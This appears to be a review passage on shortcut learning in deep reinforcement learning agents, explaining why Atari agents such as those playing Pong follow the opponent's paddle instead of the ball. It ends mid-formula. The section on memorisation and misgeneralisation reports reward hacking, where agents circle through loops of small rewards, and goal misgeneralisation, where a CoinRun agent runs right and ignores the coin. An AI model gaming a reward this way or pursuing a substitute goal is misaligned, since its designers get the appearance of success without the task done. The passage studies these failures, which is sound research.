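# Shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning agents and why it undermines human-like generalisation

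## What is shortcut learning in a game-playing agent?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, a program assigns numerical rewards to the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Such agents have learned to play board games and video games, often scoring higher than people, but high scores can hide shortcut learning. An agent relies on a shortcut when its rule for choosing actions earns reward only because, in the training game, some cue accompanies the right action without being the reason that action is right. The cue may be as simple as an opponent's position on the screen. If someone changes the game so that the cue no longer accompanies the right action, the rule fails, and it can fail even when the change makes the game easier for a person.

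### Learning from pixels and points

Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 home console, is a representative example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball knocks out. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented the software, known as ALE, that became the standard way to train and test agents on such games. At each step the agent receives an observation, by default one screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and responds with an action, one of 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The software then runs the game forward and returns the next screen and a reward, typically the change in score since the previous frame. An episode lasts from when the game is reset until it ends. A single screen does not show which way the ball is moving, so designers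 commonly give the agent a stack of the last few frames, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action from an observation. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s, and a deep agent encodes it in its network's weights. Training adjusts these weights to increase the return, the sum of future rewards. Most algorithms maximise the expected value of a discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers then judge the trained agent by the undiscounted total, which is its score in the game.

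*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent built by DeepMind, learned to play Breakout from the pixels, the controls and the score alone. Nobody told it that there was a ball, or that balls bounce. It dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball slipped behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. The score can't confirm that the agent has some grasp of balls and walls, though a spectator will readily assume it does, because training rewards any policy that earns points, whatever features of the screen the policy depends on.

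The usual way of testing agents also gives almost no evidence of how a trained agent would cope if its game changed. In the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, each trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes of a game, followed by 500 evaluation episodes of the same game with learning switched off. They tuned their algorithms' settings on five games and ran the tuned algorithms on fifty others, but on each of those fifty the agent still learned from the game on which it was scored. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) separates two aims that this kind of testing can blur: an algorithm that can learn many different tasks, and a trained agent that can cope with variations of the task it has learned. Results from fifty games, each learned from scratch, are good evidence mainly about the algorithm.

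### How researchers compare scores

A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and a poor start in another, so researchers rescale. The human-normalised score is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

where the random score is what an agent earns by pressing buttons at random. Random play therefore gets 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. Who that human is matters a good deal. For the DQN results it was a professional games tester, whereas the person whom Bellemare and colleagues used for comparison had never played an Atari game before. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, concede that the standard human baseline may understate what people can do.

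The range of possible normalised scores also differs between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the reference human −4,336.9 and perfect play −3,272, so a flawless agent gets a normalised score of only about 108%, where 100% is the human's score. In Beam Rider, an agent called MuZero reached 27,469%. One or two games can therefore account for almost all of an agent's average score.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean instead. To calculate it, researchers pool the normalised scores of all training runs on all games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Four runs that score 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 275 have an ordinary mean of about 69 and an interquartile mean of 1. The median would also resist the outlier, but it would not change if the scores on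 nearly half of the games were zero, and it needs many more runs to give a stable estimate. Studies of shortcuts still need scores for single games, because the interquartile mean ignores how low the scores in the bottom quarter are and so hides the depth of a collapse confined to a few games.

### Rules that pass one test and fail another

Most of this literature uses the definition of a shortcut from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which concerns neural networks in general. The paper's simplest example is a small network that the researchers trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between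 shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. In a task of telling stars from moons, for example, the rule "call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails when moons contain white pixels too. Other rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is called overfitting. A shortcut fits the training data and passes a test on new data of the same kind (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.). The intended solution, in this example a rule based on shape, passes all three tests.

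A test that uses the same kind of images as the training set therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however many examples it contains. The stars and moons differed in shape, position and number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so a rule based on any of these would score well. Randomly varying the size of the objects makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and varying their position does the same to the position rule, which this network had learned.

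Playing more episodes of an unaltered game tests an Atari agent under the same conditions as its training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle using either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Its score will be much the same either way, as long as the opponent behaves as usual.

Within the training game, such an agent has made no mistake, because its designers asked for points and it found a reliable way to get them. Geirhos and colleagues themselves grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that the network cannot infer it from the training data. The score can mislead, though, when somebody takes it as evidence of a skill. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that found their way through a maze, apparently by slight differences in the colour of the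 walls, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for odour. It was a mistake to treat success in the maze as evidence of colour vision, and a reader of Atari scores can make the same mistake about an agent's skill.

### Memorisation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also do well by memorising responses to the particular levels it trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score there but often did worse than random play on other levels. Under Geirhos and colleagues' scheme, this is overfitting rather than a shortcut, because it fails on new levels of the same kind, where a shortcut would still work. Getting rid of overfitting can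 take a great many training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that overfitting in the platform game CoinRun was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000.

This distinction is harder to draw in Atari games, because the original ALE contained no randomness. Every episode began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score highly by replaying one good sequence of moves without using the screen, and testing it on a new episode would not reveal this. Their countermeasure, sticky actions, makes the game occasionally repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen; Blüml and colleagues used a probability of 0.25. Sticky actions disrupt a fixed sequence but not a shortcut, because the cue is still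 on the screen and still correlates with the right move.

Reward hacking happens when designers specify a reward that differs from what they want and the agent exploits the difference. Machado and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by circling through a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a person would regard as the point of the game. The natural fix is a better reward, but this may not help with a shortcut, because the reward may already be right. Returning the ball ought to earn points in Pong, and an agent that steers by watching its opponent does return it. Shortcuts can also be harder to notice. Someone who watches an agent going round in circles can usually see that something is wrong, while an agent with a shortcut may play the training game just as its designers hoped.

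Goal misgeneralisation is the concept closest to shortcut learning, and the two partly overlap. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent could earn it only by getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication.

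It is fair to say that the coin agent also learned a shortcut, with "the right-hand end" standing in for "the coin". "Shortcut" refers to what the rule depends on, while "goal misgeneralisation" refers to one way the rule can fail, in which the agent remains competent but heads for the wrong place. A shortcut can also make an agent incompetent, as when a Pong agent starts missing balls because its opponent no longer moves as it used to. Langosco and colleagues class such failures as failures of capability. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that only makes mistakes.

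### New situations and old games

"Human-like generalisation" is used narrowly here to mean maintaining one's score when a game changes in ways that do not alter the skill it requires. For example, a person who can play Breakout should be able to play it with bricks of another colour. The term does not cover learning a new game from scratch or transferring a skill between games. It also concerns only results, so an agent could meet the standard by means that no person uses.

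The expectation that agents would generalise goes back to the start of the field. In the 2015 paper that made DQN famous, Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues wrote that agents must form efficient representations of what they sense and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". Blüml and colleagues quote this as a claim about what such agents do, and disagree with it, but read strictly, the sentence describes what a successful agent would need to do. The experiments were not a demanding test of this ability, because the new situations were 30 episodes per game with different starting conditions. DQN played 49 games with one architecture and one set of tuning parameters, and Kumaran and Hassabis report that it exceeded 75% of the professional tester's level in more than half of them.

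Five years later Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues announced Agent57, the first deep agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The last game it beat the benchmark on was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Later work tried to make learning faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares the scores of an agent called MEME after 200 million and 1 billion frames with those of Agent57 after 90 billion.

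DQN and Agent57 achieved their headline results on unaltered games. Their scores accurately measure how well they play the games they trained on, but don't show which decision rules they used. When Blüml and colleagues tested a group of agents, including DQN but not Agent57, on altered versions of the games, scores fell steeply, even on versions that people found easier.

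## Why does training on reward favour shortcuts?

A shortcut survives training when relying on it doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the training game, as with the Pong rule of following the opponent's paddle. Whether an agent develops such a rule depends on how its network learns and which situations it encounters during training.

### Equal scores, different rules

Two averages make the problem precise. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write R for the return a policy can expect in a given level. If the agent trains on n levels, then

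J_train(π) = (R₁(π) + R₂(π) + … + Rₙ(π)) / n

and J_test(π) is the average of R(π) over all the levels the game could produce. An agent that learns an ordinary Atari game has only one version to learn from, so n = 1. For such an agent, J_test can stand for the return in a variation, a copy of the game that differs from the original in one controlled respect.

In Pong, a policy π_ball that lines its paddle up with the ball and a policy π_opp that lines it up with the opponent earn the same training reward, J_train(π_ball) = J_train(π_opp), as long as the opponent tracks the ball closely. If the opponent stands still at test time, the test reward J_test(π_ball) stays high and J_test(π_opp) collapses. Training uses only J_train, so reward cannot favour one policy over the other. The problem is underdetermined, usually by a wide margin. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement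 Learning* (2022) states that many policies might fit the observed data, but few might generalise to the true mechanisms of the game.

Song and colleagues give an example in which all the policies that tie on reward can be written down. It is a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which the policy multiplies its observation by a matrix to get an action, and the cost depends on the squares of the state and the action. The policy observes the same underlying state in two encodings, one that stays the same in every level and one that is scrambled afresh for each level. On a single level, the policy can take a fraction α of its action from the stable encoding and 1 − α from the scrambled one, and its cost is the same for every α. Only α = 1 works on all levels. When the policy is trained on a single level, something other than reward has to determine α. In a neural network,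 that is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a network must output the height at which a Pong agent should hold its paddle, which is simply the height of the ball, b. Measure heights from the middle of the screen, in units that give b a variance of 1. Throughout training, the opponent's height e equals b. The network receives the ball's height at scale 1 and the opponent's at scale 3, perhaps because a paddle covers more pixels than a ball. Its output is

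w₁·b + w₂·3e

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then moves the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error here is half the average squared difference between the output and b.

Because e = b in training, the output falls short of the target by rb, where r = 1 − w₁ − 3w₂. With step size η, each step adds ηr to w₁ and 3ηr to w₂, since a change in w₂ has three times the effect on the output. So w₂ is always three times w₁, and both weights stop growing when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The trained network computes 0.1b + 0.9e, so 90% of its output comes from the opponent.

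If the opponent is then frozen at e = 0, the output drops to 0.1b and the paddle moves a tenth as far as it should. The intended solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, would also have brought the training error to zero, but gradient descent stops changing the weights once the error is zero. Song and colleagues state the general rule that gradient descent from zero weights on an underdetermined problem of this kind ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.1 for the learned solution and 1 for the intended one. If the opponent's height were supplied at scale k, it would contribute k²/(1 + k²) of the output, which is half at k = 1 and 99% at k = 10.

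This example is only an illustration. A real Pong agent is not given the correct height, sees pixels rather than two numbers, and uses a nonlinear network. Only tests on trained agents can show which cue they follow.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on counterexamples. If the opponent freezes at 0 in 1% of the training frames, only the intended solution has zero error, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. But the weights first move close to the shortcut, then cover the remaining distance roughly a thousand times more slowly, because only one frame in a hundred pushes them towards the intended solution. If training stops early, the agent still relies on the shortcut.

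### Why easy cues win

Most of the evidence on this comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An example the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing to the next update. If an easy cue is enough to classify most examples, little training signal remains for learning other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

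They define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger in the data weakens the trained network's response to j. In symbols, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the response to feature j at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a simplified setting with a very wide network, two classes, and two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples.

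In their experiment with coloured digits, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label with probability 0.9 in one part of the training data and 0.8 in the other, but only 0.1 in the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% on the test, close to the maximum of 75%, since a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The shapes were therefore learnable, but the first network failed to make proper use of them because colour was available.

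Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new network still learned colour, but it also learned the shapes, and it usually relied on shape when the two conflicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions. They compare the problem to learning chess from a book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Following the arrows does no harm in itself, but once a network can do it, training no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

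Counterexamples in the training data don't always prevent shortcut learning. One network was trained to tell blond hair from dark on 162,000 celebrity photographs, of which 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. It classified 94.6% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from its input. To vary them independently, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so equally often or less. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, in some tests to 64 times the scale of the core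 feature. Some use of the shortcut is reasonable in such data, because the two features are correlated, so they measured

bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the best possible classifier

where reliance compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut feature and how closely they follow the core feature. A bias of 0 means that the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify.

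When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little bias, unlike the one in the Pong example, because Hermann and colleagues' two features sometimes disagreed, so the data determined how much weight each should get. The features in the Pong example never disagree, which is why the linear network there could go badly wrong. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced a clear bias, and deeper networks were more biased. So a nonlinear network can rely too heavily on an easy cue even when its training data contain evidence against doing so.

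Their theory of very wide two-layer networks, which relies on several approximations, predicts that a nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, which grows with predictivity. A cue's high availability can therefore compensate for its low predictivity.

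Size on the screen is one form of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle covered four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle predicted the label less reliably. In photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than the statistics justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made it better at recognising birds in misleading surroundings. Atari screens also mix large and small objects, and the most important one is often a ball of a few pixels.

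*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models how cues compete over the course of training. It treats each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. The player's payoff is the drop in its own error, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. To measure bias, the paper compares the network's errors on pairs of examples that share the core feature but not the shortcut with its errors on pairs that share the shortcut but not the core feature. On coloured digits, the network learned colour almost at once, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias, although the noise carried no information about the label. Computing each adjustment from a smaller batch of examples reduced the bias.

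In their theory, adjustments computed from the whole data set favour the shortcut, while adjustments from small random batches favour the core feature. This would be encouraging, since nearly everyone trains on batches, but the proof assumes that the network contains a separate subnetwork for each feature. That is a strong assumption, because training has to produce those subnetworks. The theory is also hard to reconcile with gradient starvation. In one of Pezeshki and colleagues' demonstrations, on points in a plane, longer training did not make the network learn the neglected feature. The data and loss functions differ, so both results can be right, but they don't establish whether more training generally removes a shortcut.

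### How far this carries over to agents

These results come from classifiers, not game-playing agents, and some depend on details that change in reinforcement learning. Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem concerns cross-entropy, and they stress that squared error produces different dynamics. DQN learns to predict future reward using a form of squared error, so the theorem does not cover it. Other agents raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Once play goes as expected, these agents have little left to learn from, so something like gradient starvation is plausible, but only by analogy.

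The effect of network size in classifiers does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning. Greater depth increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' classifiers. But when Song and colleagues added layers to their policies for the control problem, the gap between training and test performance shrank. Larger networks also generalised better on several simulated control tasks, though this depended on the type of unit. Song and colleagues found that formulas that bound the generalisation gap in supervised learning had very little power to predict it in their experiments.

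The basic logic of the two-cue example does carry over. Song and colleagues proved a closely related result for a one-step version of their control problem. With m training levels, each with its own scrambled encoding, the solution with the smallest weights takes m/(m + 1) of its action from the stable encoding. That share is half with one level and about 91% with ten. If the misleading encoding had three times the scale of the stable one, as the opponent does in the Pong example, the share would be m/(m + 9), and it would take nine levels to reach half. Starting from random weights, as real networks do, makes generalisation worse, because gradient descent never removes the part of the initial weights that has no effect on the training levels.

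### An agent makes its own training data

A classifier's training set stays the same whatever the classifier does, so the network trains on the 1,387 blond men again in every pass. An agent's data come from its own play, so a change in policy also changes which situations it learns from.

In a hypothetical platform game, a pit follows a certain bush on the usual route, so the agent learns to jump when it sees the bush. A lower path has the same bush without a pit, and a few trips along it would expose the mistake. But the agent already scores well on the usual route, and it stops leaving that route as training makes its choices less random. It therefore meets fewer counterexamples as it improves. In the two-cue example, cutting the share of counterexamples from 1% to 0.01% makes the final approach to the intended solution a further hundred times slower.

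The game can make counterexamples uninformative. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is most clearly out of line with the ball when the opponent has just missed. By then the agent has won the point and the position of its own paddle no longer matters, so the agent cannot learn from these frames whether to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle.

An agent that learns from its own play can also correct a shortcut. If following the wrong cue loses points, the agent will encounter the situations where it fails, and the lost reward will push its policy away from the shortcut. A fixed set of recorded games might contain none of these situations. Self-generated data therefore tend to eliminate shortcuts that reduce reward in the training game and preserve those that reduce it little or not at all.

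### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for an agent that ties reward to visible features that don't affect how the game works. They found an example in an agent trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the character runs through a level from left to right. The agent earned reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they indicate how far the agent has got in a level it knows.

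The researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached their training target of 5,000 points. They then trained other agents with the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle and tested them on 11 new levels. The average score of a small convolutional network rose from 1,052 to 1,141, and that of a deeper one from 1,130 to 1,250, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

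Removing information improved performance, which is hard to explain unless the agent had been using that information badly. But the gain was only about 10%, and scores on new levels remained low. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining shortfall came from background scenery, unfamiliar obstacles or ordinary lack of skill.

New Sonic levels differ in many ways at once, so Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which only the observation changes. If s is the true state of the game, the agent in level θ observes

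φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f is the part of the observation that looks the same in every level, g_θ is the part that changes from level to level, and h combines them. The rules and rewards stay fixed. A policy that ignores g_θ would score the same in every level, so if a policy scores differently on training and test levels, the difference must come from its use of g_θ.

They also showed agents only the changing part, which leaves nothing to learn except the individual levels. In the control problem, a small convolutional network with about 600,000 weights memorised 30 levels but not 50. A deeper design with 622,000 weights memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version with 823,000 could not memorise even 2. How readily an agent learns irrelevant detail evidently depends on the design of its network as well as on its size.

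The distinction Geirhos and colleagues draw between overfitting and shortcuts is less clear for an Atari agent, because it often has just one level. The opponent's habit of following the ball is both a detail of that level and a fixed rule of the game, and the agent has no second level in which the two could differ.

### When a visible game is partly hidden

Reinforcement learning also has a difficulty that does not depend on misleading cues. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that limited training makes a fully visible game act as a partly hidden one. In its example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. Training on reward produces a map reader, because the robot can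 learn to read every map from its training zoos perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been better.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current observation is enough to choose the best action. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read them, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. A task with hidden information is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues call this kind an epistemic POMDP because the agent's own lack of knowledge hides the information.

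Formally, let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that M is the true game. Each test episode then works as if someone drew a game M from this distribution and had the agent play it without knowing which game it was. If the probabilities are sound, a policy's expected return in this guessing task equals its expected return in the real test. The best policy can therefore include actions that are not the best in any candidate game, just as peeking is not the best action in any zoo with a legible map. Standard training looks for the best policy in one fully known game, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy it finds can be arbitrarily worse at test time.

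They demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is correct, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to give the same label every time it saw a given picture. This works perfectly on pictures it has learned, but if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it keeps repeating that guess. They compared DQN with an agent that guesses at random after a first mistake and one that tries labels in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better than DQN on new pictures. This is another case of equal J_train and unequal J_test, but without a spurious correlation.

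Suppose an agent must guess the label of a new picture until it is right, and the training evidence gives a probability of 0.64 that the picture is a shirt and 0.36 that it is a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" is right on the first guess 64% of the time and never right otherwise. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat", which takes 1.36 guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot rule out labels it has tried, but it can vary its answers at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, here in the ratio 4 to 3, which takes 1.96 guesses on average.

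For larger tasks, Ghosh and colleagues proposed an algorithm called LEEP, which they describe as a crude approximation to their theory. It trains several policies (four in these tests), each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each for departing from their combination. The combined policy can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. They compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

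The argument applies only loosely to Pong. An agent that has played one version cannot know whether the ball or the opponent matters, and a cautious policy would allow for both. But the theory predicts good results only if the agent's prior assumptions included the altered game as a serious possibility, and nothing in ordinary Atari training adds it. The zookeeper example also makes a low score on new levels harder to interpret, because the zookeeper looks at the right thing, the map, but fails because it has not learned to read it well enough.

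## How can one tell what an agent is relying on?

In Pong, two paddles face each other across the screen, and each player tries to send the ball past the other. The first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height matches the ball's with a slight lag. To measure how closely the two match, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let an agent press buttons at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, where 1 would mean that the two heights always rise and fall in exact proportion.

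Because the two heights are so highly correlated, watching an agent play ordinary Pong reveals very little about which one it follows. Finding out requires either reading the agent's rule or giving the agent screens on which the heights differ, and Delfosse and colleagues did both.

### A policy that people can read

Nobody can tell what rule an ordinary deep network follows by looking at its weights. Delfosse and colleagues therefore built agents, called SCoBots, with a concept bottleneck, a stage where the network must reduce its input to a list of named quantities and then choose an action using only those quantities.

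The agent starts with a list of the objects on the screen, with each one's type, size, colour, and current and previous position. In these experiments the list came from the game's memory, through a tool called OCAtari, so it was almost free of errors. Fixed, hand-written functions then convert the objects into relations, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns by PPO to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no comparisons that imitates the network's choices.

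Anyone can then trace the comparisons that led to the action on a given screen. On one Skiing screen, for example, the tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left-hand flag, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball's position.

The researchers had not been looking for this. They examined the opponent's movements only after seeing the tree, and then noticed that the opponent tracks the ball. They suggest that the paddle was the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on screen. This is plausible for an agent that learns from pixels, but it is less clear why flicker should matter to one that gets object positions from the game's memory.

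The tree has limits as evidence. It describes an agent that received named objects, and an agent trained on pixels could have learned something else. It also imitates a network, so it may simplify what the network does. And it can only use quantities that people chose to supply. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts do not yet cover the layout of a maze, which matters in Ms. Pac-Man. For pixel agents, the tree therefore supplied a hypothesis that researchers had to test by changing the game.

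### Hiding the opponent, then freezing it

The researchers first made the opponent in Pong invisible without changing how it played, a version they call NoEnemy. In ordinary Pong, their pixel agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, both above the reference human's 14.6. In NoEnemy, both fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents did much the same, and one that easily beat its opponent in the ordinary game could no longer return the ball.

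An agent can still play the game when the opponent is hidden, because the ball alone provides enough information. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained SCoBots without it, and those agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

A pixel agent could also have failed in NoEnemy because a Pong screen with only one paddle is unfamiliar, and a network may respond badly to an unfamiliar image even if it wasn't relying on the missing object. A second variation, LazyEnemy, reduces this worry by keeping the opponent on the screen and changing only how it moves.

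The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues implement LazyEnemy with software that overwrites the console's memory while the game runs. One memory cell controls the ball's horizontal speed, and a positive value means that the ball is heading for the agent. As long as the value is positive, the software keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball, and then it moves as usual.

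An agent that follows the ball has nothing to relearn here, and if anything, its opponent is in a worse position for the next shot. An agent that copies the opponent will wait at about the height from which the opponent hit the ball, which is the right place only if the ball flies roughly level.

Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel agents trained only on the ordinary game: DQN, three variants of DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Of the variants, C51 predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of their average, MDQN adds a term to the reward that discourages the policy from becoming too certain, and i-DQN learns a chain of predictions in which each is the target for the next. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and corrects for the slightly outdated policies that played them. The scores below are interquartile means over 30 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals in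 brackets.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Share of lead over random play kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) | 14% |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) | 30% |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) | 15% |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) | 7% |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) | 12% |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) | 90% |

The last column uses Delfosse and colleagues' score for random play in ordinary Pong, −20.7, and assumes that random play scores the same in LazyEnemy. On that assumption, DQN's lead over random play shrank from 39.7 points to 5.7.

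Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, and their scores fell by far more than the uncertainty in them. These agents needed the opponent to move normally while the ball was coming towards them, although returning the ball doesn't require that. They still played somewhat better than random, so they may have made some use of the ball or been standing in the right place for level shots.

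### Why did IMPALA hold up?

IMPALA lost only 3 points, and its two confidence intervals overlap. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA is generally robust because of its correction for outdated policies, its way of collecting experience, and smoother changes to its policy, but they did not test any of these explanations. Elsewhere they conclude more broadly that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm for how well it adapts, which would suggest that IMPALA's larger network explains its robustness instead.

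The paper is inconsistent about which network the PPO agents used. According to the main text, every agent except IMPALA used the standard DQN network, but according to the appendix, the PPO agents used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, PPO collapsed with much the same network as IMPALA, so the network alone cannot explain IMPALA's result, whereas if the main text is right, the network remains a good candidate explanation.

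Failing to perfect the shortcut would not be enough to explain why IMPALA held up in altered Pong. IMPALA had a mediocre score of 9 in ordinary Pong, but C51 scored only 5 and still collapsed when the game was altered. The agents also came from different sources, and IMPALA needed a separate software set-up for its evaluation. With so many differences, the comparison cannot isolate a cause. That would take agents that differ in one component at a time, such as PPO with each of the two networks. IMPALA also did not hold up in every game. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 altered games in Blüml and colleagues' main comparison.

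### What heat maps left out

Researchers had been looking inside Atari agents for years before anyone reported the Pong shortcut. Their usual tool was the saliency map, also called a heat map. An influential version came from Samuel Greydanus and colleagues in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018). Their method, which Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe and adapt, blurs a small patch of the current frame and measures how much the output changes. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the saliency is

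S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

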